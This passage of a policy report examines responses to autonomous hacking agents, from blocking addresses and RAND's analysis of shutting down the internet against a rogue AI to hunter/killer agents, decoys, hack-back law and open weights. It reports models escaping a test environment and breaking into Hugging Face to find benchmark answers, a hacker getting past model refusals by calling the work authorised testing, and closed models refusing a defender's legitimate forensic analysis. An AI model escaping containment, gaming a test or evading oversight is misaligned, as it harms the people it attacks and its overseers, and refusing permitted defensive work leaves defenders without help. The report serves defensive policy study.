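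Identification would also do little to protect the neglected portals that ARTEX is good at finding, because an owner who has forgotten a portal will not install a signature check on it.

Businesses also have commercial reasons to want agents to identify themselves. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. A large website could use a signature requirement to keep out competitors' agents as well as dangerous ones. This is a good reason to leave the choice to individual websites for now, and to use signatures mainly to let trusted agents through.

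### Disconnecting a country

A national government can order telecom companies to stop carrying traffic into and out of the country. Agents abroad then lose access to targets in the country, and agents inside it lose access to targets abroad. Those inside can still attack domestic targets unless the government shuts down domestic networks too. People in the country also lose access to foreign websites, payments and cloud services, and lose contact with relatives abroad.

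Governments have often restricted network access, though for other purposes. Schneier on Security's *How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon* (2025) cites the digital rights group Access Now, which has recorded 855 shutdowns in India and 149 in Myanmar, followed by Pakistan and Iran. Many shutdowns cover only a region or certain services. In 2022 and June 2025, Iran cut access in layers, pushing people off the global internet and onto a national network that the state monitors and censors. Belarus reportedly cut access during elections. In 2024, governments disabled parts of the internet at least 16 times during school or university exams.

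These cases show that a determined state can disconnect most of its population from the internet. They are weak evidence that a state could contain an agent this way, because the agent might use a satellite link or already have copies abroad.

### RAND's analysis of a global shutdown

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025, RAND PE-A4361-1), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examines whether the United States could shut down the internet everywhere. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the survival of the US government.

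He considers only measures that could have a worldwide effect and that the United States might take alone at short notice. He leaves out local measures, such as dividing a network into sections or cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he thinks these are probably essential to an overall strategy. His doubts about a global shutdown are therefore not an argument against blocking an address or isolating a machine.

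Vermeer's paper examines three ways to attempt a shutdown, though he does not campaign for one. He told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026).

#### Withdrawing the routes

The internet is a collection of separately run networks, which engineers call autonomous systems. Each uses the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. A message from Seoul to Paris follows these announcements from one network to the next. If a network withdraws its announcements, the others no longer have a route to it, even though the cables still work.

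A few very large companies, the Tier 1 providers, form the internet's backbone. Vermeer estimates that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if they all withdrew their route announcements at once. Disconnecting the rest would require all roughly 200,000 autonomous systems to withdraw theirs too. The providers could instead reject new routes and ignore their neighbours' withdrawals, as one did by accident in a major outage in 2020.

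A saboteur could also exploit BGPSec, an addition to BGP that uses digital certificates to prove that announcements are genuine. The certificates depend on five regional registries. Anyone who controlled the registries' top-level keys could cancel the large providers' certificates, and networks that check certificates would then reject those providers' routes. This would currently affect few networks. In an unrepresentative 2022 survey of companies interested in routing security, only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested an early version of BGPSec.

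Withdrawing the routes would work only if three assumptions hold. The first is that the US government could gain control of nearly all the Tier 1 providers at once, though most are probably based in other countries. The second is that the providers could stop traffic quickly, even though automatic monitoring might detect the change and reverse it. The third is that the AI could not build its own fast routes through smaller and private networks, which Vermeer thinks may be unrealistic for a highly capable AI. Coercing only the American providers would be easier, but it might merely cut the United States off from the rest of the world.

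#### Disabling the directory

The domain name system (DNS) translates domain names into numerical addresses. Its 13 root servers direct each query to the registry for the name's ending, such as .com. Twelve organisations run these servers, using nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the twelve are headquartered in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers DNS a more practical target than BGP for the US government.

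The government would have to take over all twelve root server operators and shut down every copy of the servers. Even then, domain names would keep working for a while, because other servers store recent answers and some administrators keep their own copies of the root file. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day.

The larger problem is that an AI can manage without domain names. People use them because long numbers are hard to remember, but software can store the IP addresses it needs in advance. Vermeer therefore doubts that losing DNS would hinder a clever AI much.

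That objection is weaker for the agents of 2026. ARTEX often reaches its model through an online service, and software usually finds such services by name. A DNS failure would therefore stop many of these agents, at least until their operators entered addresses by hand. But it would also stop hospitals, shops and banks, so it would do far too much harm to be used against ordinary criminals.

#### Unplugging the exchange points

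Networks connect their equipment at exchange points to pass traffic to each other. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 and more than 1,500 active exchange points, depending on the definition. There are also more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and such cables carry an estimated 99 per cent of traffic between continents.

A few sites handle a disproportionate share of internet traffic, including exchanges in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and northern Virginia. One estimate is that 50 to 70 per cent of internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in a single Virginia county. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

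A partial shutdown of the internet would leave some connections working, because large technology companies have private links, including undersea cables, and satellites and domestic networks would remain. Disconnecting the whole internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous agreement between governments. Explosives or power cuts would be quicker, but there are too many sites to destroy without international help. Vermeer judges a complete shutdown technically infeasible unless the internet is first rebuilt to allow rapid disconnection.

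Even a partial disconnection could slow an agent's spread, because model weights are large. At ten megabits per second, copying Kimi K3 would take two weeks instead of a few hours, and even the much smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash would take about 35 hours. Slow connections would do much less to hinder coordination between existing copies, because instructions from one copy to another may fill only a few kilobytes and would still arrive almost at once.

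All three methods would leave the existing copies running. People would still have to find and remove them, and organise that work without the internet. Vermeer also expects massive economic harm, because industrial controls, payments, traffic systems and public safety services depend on the same connections.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

Vermeer also considers exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which can create damaging voltages in wires and circuits. At the benchmark peak field strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre conductor would pick up 500 volts. But a single explosion would produce more than three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

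The pulse's effect on data centres is uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and Barnett adds that some data centres have purpose-built shielding. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people need electricity too. Other nuclear states would see the launches as a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer's method would make sense only if the pulse hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity, and he concludes that it may not be viable.

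He considers specialised counter-agents, which the next section covers, relatively more promising but highly speculative. Otherwise he recommends prevention, and agreeing plans with other countries before a crisis so that many local and national responses could happen quickly. These are, in effect, the kind of measures he had excluded from his analysis.

### What officials chose in a simulated crisis

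RAND has also run four exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), in which current and former officials, analysts and researchers played the US president's senior security advisers. They had to respond to a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

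In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down the riskiest systems selectively, and questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machines and infrastructure. They considered isolating possibly compromised data centres a "no-regret" step, worth taking whoever was behind the attack. They also asked for a list of infrastructure to unplug first, and one group said it would need a secure way to communicate if the agents had compromised the telephone and internet networks.

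The participants' choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. They wanted to work with China to lock down networks against a rogue agent, but would have treated an attack by China as an act of war. They wanted a channel to Beijing set up in advance, because a government that wrongly blamed China in the first week might lose a partner it needed a week later.

The exercises suggest that experienced officials would try narrow measures first. Some participants proposed electromagnetic pulse weapons, but only as the most extreme option on a list that began with isolating one infected data centre. Each exercise lasted two hours and required no preparation, so the results are not evidence that any measure would work.

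### Legal powers in the United States

American authorities usually need a court order to restrict network access. The Justice Department can obtain a warrant to seize a domain name that criminals have used. It can seize .com and .net domains even when their owners are abroad, because an American company, Verisign, runs the registry for both. The department can also ask a court for an injunction against continuing fraud, and has used such injunctions to cut infected computers off from the criminals controlling them. Companies such as Microsoft have obtained similar orders through civil lawsuits.

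Since 2016, a US rule has let a single federal judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers spread over five or more judicial districts. The FBI has used warrants under this rule to remove malicious software from privately owned machines. The rule would be useful against an agent with many copies in the United States, but an American warrant gives the FBI no authority over computers abroad.

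Sanctions can reach foreign hosts. The Treasury can bar Americans from doing business with a hosting company, which puts pressure on American networks to stop serving it. No court has to approve the decision beforehand.

The power to disconnect on a larger scale is much less certain. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war, but no president has used it to shut down the internet. A court might not accept that a rogue agent acting for no state is a threat of war. Even a valid order would bind only companies within American jurisdiction, which is why Vermeer's plans depend on foreign cooperation or coercion.

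### Legal powers in Britain

British authorities mostly rely on companies to act voluntarily. This works well with domestic companies, but the UK government says most registries and registrars are abroad and want a court order. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, creates orders to suspend domain names and IP addresses. *UK Crime and Policing Act*, a guide from Nominet, the .uk registry, explains the rules for domain names.

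The police, the National Crime Agency and several other bodies can apply to a judge for an order suspending a domain name. The judge must find that someone is using or will use the name for serious crime, and that the case has a link to the UK, such as a British victim or a device located there. Suspension must also be necessary and proportionate. The judge must also find either that the name is likely to stay accessible without an order, or that a voluntary suspension would risk seriously harming efforts to stop the crime. An order can last up to 12 months, and a judge can extend it. It can apply to companies overseas, although a foreign company may ignore it.

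These conditions fit an attacker who runs an agent better than they fit a self-replicating agent, because "serious crime" means an offence, and most offences require a person who intended something. If nobody intended what the agent did, a judge might have no crime to base the order on. Parliament could fix this by adding harmful automated activity to the definition of "serious crime".

The new powers also need secondary legislation before they take effect. Nominet reported that the Home Office expected to have it in place by the end of November 2026, but that the date might change.

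The Communications Act 2003 lets ministers direct the regulator, Ofcom, to have a provider suspend or restrict its network for reasons of national security or public safety. Some politicians want a power aimed at AI. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed one in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), with help from ControlAI, the campaign group that published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. A minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it hosts, if the system had helped to compromise a network and created a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed premises or turned systems off themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation.

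The amendment would not let ministers shut down the internet, although it is often called a kill switch. It also might not cover an agent that a criminal runs alone on a rented server, because Sobel's definition covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services. In September, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

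The UK government opposes the idea, so it is unlikely to become law. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports a statement to the BBC that blocking models in the UK would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. This is true, but an attack on British hospitals may be run from a British data centre, and shutting down that data centre would then help. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government instead tabled an amendment on 19 October to improve how it learns from AI-related cyber incidents.

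### Human-rights objections to shutdowns

People use the internet to call for help, find medical advice, receive wages and report what their government is doing. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information. Governments may restrict that freedom only by law, and only when necessary for an aim such as national security or public order. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council condemned measures that deliberately prevent or disrupt access to information online. In 2022 the UN's human rights office found that shutdowns very rarely meet the proportionality test.

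Courts have applied the same reasoning to narrower blocks. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey because a court there had blocked all of Google Sites to block one website. India's Supreme Court held in 2020 that the government could not suspend internet access indefinitely and had to publish its orders so people could challenge them.

These rules allow some emergency measures. Cutting off internet access for a few hours could be proportionate if that was the only way to prevent mass deaths. But the government would have to show that disconnection was likely to work. If Vermeer is right that a capable AI could find other routes, and that its copies would keep running anyway, a global shutdown would fail this test, however serious the threat.

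Governments could also abuse a power to restrict network access. The public would have little way to check an official claim that a dangerous agent was loose in the country's networks, and a government facing protests might use such a claim to justify a shutdown. Some states already switch off the internet to stop exam cheating, and they are unlikely to reserve an AI emergency power for catastrophes. Any such power should therefore expire within days unless a court or parliament renews it, and the government should have to publish its evidence afterwards.

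### One server and 10,000 machines

Suppose an operator uses an agent on a rented server in the Netherlands to attack dental clinics in Britain. A clinic can isolate the computer the agent has entered and block the server's address within minutes, without harming anyone else. The operator can move to a new server or send traffic through a relay, so the block may not last, but it gives investigators time to find the hosting company. If the agent uses a fake login page, the registry can suspend the page's domain name.

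Suppose an agent with a small open-weight model has copied itself to 10,000 machines in sixty countries, each of which holds the weights and can run them. Many are home computers whose internet providers place several customers behind one address. Blocking all the addresses would also cut off uninvolved customers who share them.

| Measure | One operator on a rented server | An agent on 10,000 machines |
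|---|---|---|
| Isolating machines | The clinic removes the agent's foothold | Stops each isolated copy from spreading, but thousands of owners must act |
| Blocking addresses | Works until the operator moves or uses a relay | Lists soon go out of date and catch innocent people |
| Suspending domains | Disables fake login pages and control servers reached by name | Can cut all copies off from shared instructions |
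| Disconnecting a hosting network | Justified if the host ignores complaints | Affects only the copies at that host |
| Requiring identification | The agent can pose as a person | The copies can pose as people |
| Disconnecting a country | Grossly disproportionate | Keeps out foreign copies, but not those already inside |
| Shutting down the internet | Grossly disproportionate | Slows new copying and leaves every copy running |

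Suspending a domain is less decisive against these agents than against a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers. Ordinary botnet software acts only on orders from a server, so the machines fall idle when police seize that server. An agent with its own model could keep choosing targets without orders, though perhaps less effectively than with help from other copies.

How quickly owners isolate machines matters as much as how many they isolate. If an agent had 10,000 copies, each on its own machine, and owners isolated 95 per cent of those machines, 500 copies would remain. If that number then doubled every day, there would be 10,000 again in less than five days. Responders would have to isolate machines faster than the agent could spread to new ones, while owners fixed the vulnerability it was using to get in.

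Internet providers could impose many of these restrictions. A provider that saw the same unusual traffic from hundreds of homes could limit those customers to emergency calls, security updates and instructions for cleaning their machines. Those households would temporarily lose some access, without affecting their neighbours. But providers in sixty countries would have to recognise the same signs within the same few days, and their governments would need to have agreed beforehand on who would warn the providers.

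## The case for stronger defences and defensive agents

Some people would put most of the effort into protecting the systems that criminals attack, by repairing the flaws that let agents in. They expect criminals to obtain capable models whatever governments do about releases, hosting companies and networks. An internet provider that disconnects an infected home also leaves the original flaw unrepaired.

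### Why begin with the target

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that governments cannot keep dangerous models away from criminals. He says governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. They should put less effort into export bans and compulsory safeguards, and more into securing government and company systems.

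His main example involves closed models. A hacker in Ethiopia used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, giving the models vague instructions and describing the work as authorised testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and rewording the request more mildly worked each time.

Uren concludes that nobody can tell honest security work from crime without knowing the user's intent, while a repaired server keeps intruders out whatever their intent. The example is weaker support for his claim that controlling access is hopeless, because the hacker depended on two companies that could have closed the accounts if they had noticed.

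*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* goes much further. It argues that if defenders could stop even a superintelligent AI whenever it tried to do harm, it would matter much less who had built or directed it, and open models would no longer threaten human survival. Nobody has shown that such a defence is possible. Writing for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues more modestly in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

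### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC believes good practice would have prevented nearly every AI-assisted attack it had seen, based on how the attackers got in. Faisal lists the weaknesses: keys that programmers had left in shared code by mistake, default passwords, services with no login, cloud systems with the wrong settings, and poorly protected APIs. A forgotten key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving such weaknesses in place.

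It tells organisations to fix these weaknesses and to limit how many requests each account or key can make. Such limits are particularly useful against fast agents. At the pace Microsoft recorded, Storm-0940 could make 174,000 sign-in attempts in an hour. If every account allowed ten attempts an hour, the group would have to spread its guesses over 17,400 accounts to maintain that pace.

Defenders can also watch for the rapid retries and unusual volumes of requests that current agents produce, though they have to react quickly. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a type of vulnerability known since the 1990s that lets a visitor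 to a website slip commands into its database.

The NCSC can only count attacks that somebody noticed, so its evidence might miss a quiet agent that got past good defences. Martin reports that the agency expects attacks may become quieter if the makers of future frameworks prioritise stealth.

Good security practice may not be enough against the best models if nobody is watching for intruders. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which followed many recommended security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its safeguards off, completed the attack in all twelve runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes, and the median cost was $168. No security staff were watching the network, and a setup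 mistake gave the models more access than the institute had intended, so a well-guarded company might do better.

The NCSC responded on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. Before then, it wants organisations to take unnecessary services off the internet, patch the remaining ones within hours instead of days, and replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can patch. It also recommends passkeys, which are much harder to steal than passwords, and backups that staff have tested.

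Patching within hours is risky because a faulty patch can stop a working system. Johnson notes that American policymakers are already concerned about outages that seem to come partly from the rush to patch flaws found by AI. A hospital may need to pay for a spare copy of its important systems so that it can test each patch first.

### Agents that repair their owner's code

The safest defensive agents work only on a copy of their owner's software. They read the code, guess where a flaw might be and write an input that should trigger it. If the program crashes or reveals data, that is good evidence that the flaw is real. The agent then changes the code to fix the flaw and reruns the tests. A programmer can reject a bad repair before it reaches customers.

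In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a competition for automated systems of this kind. The competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. Finding flaws was easier than fixing them, even in a contest designed to reward both, though models have improved greatly since then.

The gap is wider outside a contest, because people have to check, publish and install each repair. In October 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Software makers issued patches at a record rate in the summer of 2026, according to Martin, and every customer then had to install them.

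British officials have tried the approach on the government's own software. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams used leading models to scan public code from across government. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the government was finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. Attackers can read the same code, so the government gains only if it fixes the flaws before they find them.

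The NCSC is more cautious in its guidance for other organisations. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the agency warns that finding flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them. Staff may spend weeks on obscure flaws while a well-known one stays open, and anyone who steals the list learns where the system is weak. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and attack customers who have not updated. The NCSC therefore wants organisations to rank flaws by how easily someone could exploit them. It says that for most organisations, patching known flaws and controlling access still matter more than hunting for new flaws.

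### Agents that guard their owner's network

An agent can also watch a live network and act against an intruder, for example by locking an account or disconnecting a machine. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a planned national system for government networks and critical infrastructure. "Red" agents would search for weaknesses as an attacker would, and "blue" agents would defend against them. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention. In July 2026 the NCSC had not said when it would start building the system, according to CPO Magazine, so there are no results to judge yet.

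In September the NCSC's own chief technology officer for architecture warned against relying on defensive agents in *One does not simply defend agentically* (Chismon, 2026). The paper begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker's agent can tell when it has succeeded, because the stolen password works or the malicious program reports back, so it can try something, see the result and try again. A defensive agent often gets no such signal. If nothing happens after it blocks an address, it may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

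Mistakes also tend to harm defenders more than attackers. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital appointments. No AI agent was involved, but an agent with permission to change every machine in a company could make the same kind of mistake.

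Even an accurate detector can do a lot of damage if it acts on its own. Suppose a hospital's agent checks 100,000 logins a day, ten of them by an intruder. If it blocks all ten but also wrongly blocks one in every thousand honest logins, it will block about 100 honest logins a day. About ten of every eleven blocked logins will then belong to staff, some of whom may be treating patients.

Chismon would judge each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Locking a clerk's account scores well because it affects one person and a colleague can undo it in a minute, while changing a firewall rule for a whole hospital scores badly. Martin reports that Chismon would start with safer work, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts, and would have organisations keep improving their security in traditional ways in the meantime.

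A defensive agent is also a new target, because it has to read files and messages in which an intruder may have planted misleading text. The NCSC tells organisations never to give an agent unrestricted access to critical systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC's rule that an agent is not ready for use if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. Few agents able to defend a whole network at machine speed would meet that standard.

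Supporters of automation reply that waiting for a person is dangerous too. In the Argentine attack, a security team that started work an hour and a half late would have found the intruder already inside. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* that defenders cannot wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before adapting, but adds that future defences will do little good if preventable weaknesses stay open. The two positions are compatible if agents take small, reversible steps by themselves and people decide the rest. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns that defenders will need the best AI tools and may, in the longer term, come to depend on the few companies that supply them.

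### Decoys

A decoy is a fake server, file or password that no honest user has a reason to touch, so decoys avoid most of the false alarms that make automatic responses risky. They also work well against agents that try everything they find. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs of the ARTEX agent against systems in Amazon's cloud. The agent touched a canary, a decoy that raises an alarm, in every run, and in most runs it did so within five minutes.

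Tracebit sells decoys and set up the test itself. The small number of runs also leaves some doubt, because canaries that missed one attack in twenty would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching 59 in a row. But the result is strong for a cheap measure, and it depends on the agent being thorough, which attackers would be reluctant to give up.

Other decoys waste an attacker's money. *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?* (Landymore, 2026) reports that researchers at Baldur, a Danish security company, tricked ARTEX into scanning the machine it was running on, using up inference that a real attacker would have paid for. They then set a trap to take over that machine. The model detected the first version, but a revised one gave them remote control.

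NebuSec's *ArtexPot* is a set of seven free honeypots (decoys that imitate real systems) built for this purpose. The company describes them as "honeypots that hack the hacking agent back". *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) summarises the company's own report of its laboratory tests on ARTEX 0.3.15. In these tests, six of the honeypots ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's container, the compartment that separates it from the rest of the computer, in 33 of 36 runs. The seventh succeeded in all eight of its runs.

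The traps that worked all exploited weaknesses in ARTEX itself rather than using prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the model in the material it reads. Attackers could therefore defeat them by repairing the framework, and NebuSec has published the details they would need. The company argues that secrecy is not a lasting defence, according to yam News's *反制AI滲透測試工具* (2026). That is reasonable, but a canary will probably stay useful longer than a trap that relies on a bug in one version of one tool.

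### When a defender may act on someone else's machine

Unlike a canary, which stays on its owner's network, ArtexPot runs code on someone else's computer. NebuSec tested it on its own copies of ARTEX, which poses no legal problem, but using it against a real attacker might. Guy Amir, chief executive of Vision Security, has warned that hijacking an attacker's machine could lead to legal disputes in some countries, yam News reports.

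The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to deliberately damage one with malicious code. It exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work, but not victims who hack back. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also forbids unauthorised access and has no exception for self-defence. A company that used ArtexPot could argue that the attacker's agent fetched and ran the code itself. That might be a stronger defence than the company would have if it broke in directly, but relying on it would be risky.

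Members of Congress tried to change this in 2017 and again in 2019 by introducing the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. It would have let victims, after notifying the FBI, enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt a continuing attack. Congress passed neither version. The main objection is that the computer used in the attack often belongs to another victim. Attackers have run open-weight models in hijacked cloud accounts, so a bank that struck back at an agent running in one might damage an innocent company's systems.

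Courts can authorise governments to act on other people's computers in ways that victims may not. In June 2026 Canada's main intelligence service obtained a warrant to remove a botnet's malicious software from servers, home routers and smart devices in Canada, according to Uren. He also reports that Dutch police cleaned 14,971 websites that criminals were using to spread fake software updates. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed a Chinese group's software, PlugX, from about 4,258 American computers.

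The FBI did not need an agent for the PlugX operation because the software contained a command to delete itself. The FBI tested that command before sending it, so it could tell the judge exactly what would happen on each machine. An agent that chose its own methods would give the judge much less to assess. A court could still limit the agent to one named program, a fixed list of actions and an expiry date, and require a full record of what it did. Those limits would probably suit routine clean-ups, but they might hinder the agent against an opponent that changes its behaviour.

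### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer considers what might work against a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival. Both of his proposals involve sending software onto machines the AI has taken over.

"Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would deprive the rogue AI of computing power. They would copy themselves from machine to machine and fill each processor with useless calculations, much as criminals' hidden programs use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. They would need to break into systems, adapt to each one and survive the rogue AI's attempts to delete them. They would also deprive the machines' owners of computing power, so a hospital might function no better with vermin on its servers than with rogue agents.

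Vermeer would ideally build in a switch to turn the vermin off after the crisis, but treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it, and because recovery might have to wait in an emergency this extreme. Without the switch, people would be left with a second self-spreading program that nobody could turn off.

The "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. It would need enough freedom to outwit an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer thinks these requirements may be incompatible. If a person has to approve each action, the rogue AI can move before approval arrives. If designers remove the approval step, they have released another powerful agent that spreads by breaking into computers, and they must trust that it has the goals they intended.

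The hunter/killer might have an important advantage in computing power. A rogue AI would have to gather its computing power from hijacked devices, while a government could give its own agent whole data centres. Vermeer suggests that this might make up for the restrictions needed to control the agent. The extra computing power would help it plan and find flaws, but would help less with speed if each action still waited for a human decision.

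Even a simple worm written with good intentions can do harm. In August 2003 the Welchia worm entered Windows computers through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its search for more machines flooded networks with traffic and disrupted Air Canada's check-in. A hunter/killer would be far harder to predict than Welchia, which could not learn or change its plans and was programmed to delete itself in 2004.

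There is no good case for using vermin or hunter/killers against today's agents, because these agents have human operators and ordinary defences can often stop them. Research conducted on isolated networks would be more defensible, since it could show whether a tightly controlled agent can keep up with an uncontrolled one before anyone has to rely on the controlled agent.

### Knowing who is responsible

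A defender that acts outside its own network needs to know whose machine it is entering and who is behind the attack. In RAND's crisis exercises, players' responses depended on who they thought was responsible, and those who suspected China considered mobilising forces around Taiwan. A hunter/killer that entered Chinese networks during such a crisis could look like an American attack.

Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted a way to establish quickly who owned an attacking agent and whether the attack was deliberate. The players also discussed capturing copies of the agent's model for study, and thought the government might need help from AI companies, which employ most of the people with the right skills. Open weights would make an agent's owner harder to identify. Identifying an agent's model as DeepSeek, for example, would not reveal who was operating it, because anyone can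 download DeepSeek.

Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed players towards more aggressive responses. Whoever was responsible, they would isolate data centres and strengthen defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, among other steps. They also wanted backup systems that would still work if an attack had compromised the main ones. About fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest mostly analysts, so the exercises are better evidence of what decision-makers would ask than of what a government would do.

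### Who has to do the work

People who would restrict releases or hosting reply, with good reason, that millions of organisations would have to secure their own systems, and many have failed to follow the same advice for decades. The NCSC can tell a dental clinic to patch within hours, but the clinic may have no one who knows how. The clinic would also bear much of the burden, even though it did not publish the model or write the faulty software.

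Some experts accept that the coming years will be painful. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares them to a forest fire that also clears the brush that fuels such fires, Johnson reports. Organisations that replace their old systems may well end up more secure, but a small hospital that loses its records in the process may not recover enough to benefit.

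Governments can shift some of the burden to the companies that make the software. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to sell them without known exploitable flaws and to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. One manufacturer can then fix a flaw for thousands of clinics that could not have found it themselves. But these duties will generally not apply to products already on the market by then, including many old servers and forgotten portals.

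## The case for keeping weights open

By 2026, AI models were among the fastest tools security teams had for reading attack code. People who want weights to stay open argue that defenders should be able to own such a model outright, without a company or government deciding what they may do with it. They also argue that publishing weights keeps AI cheap, open to inspection and out of the control of a few firms. Many of these advocates sell chips, hosting or products built on free models, so they would profit from the policy they recommend. Some of their opponents sell closed models and have the opposite interest.

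### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's data-processing software run the agent's code. Over a weekend the agent collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion.

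Staff then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because it contained real attack commands and malicious code. Fortune (2026) names the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

The team switched to GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. Agents using the model went through the whole log, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. Because the model ran locally, this second analysis sent no attack data or stolen credentials to anyone else.

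Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. They had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off its usual filters. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate this attack by closed models.

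### What the case proves

The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender in an emergency, because a filter for malicious code will detect it in an investigator's request as well as in an attacker's.

The evidence that Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 is weaker. *The HuggingFace Hack*, which Robinson wrote for LRQA, a company that sells security services, finds no evidence that ordinary forensic methods would have failed. Hugging Face itself estimated the time saved. The analysis also left some questions unresolved. Rob Lee, writing for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reports that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover test code from real malicious software.

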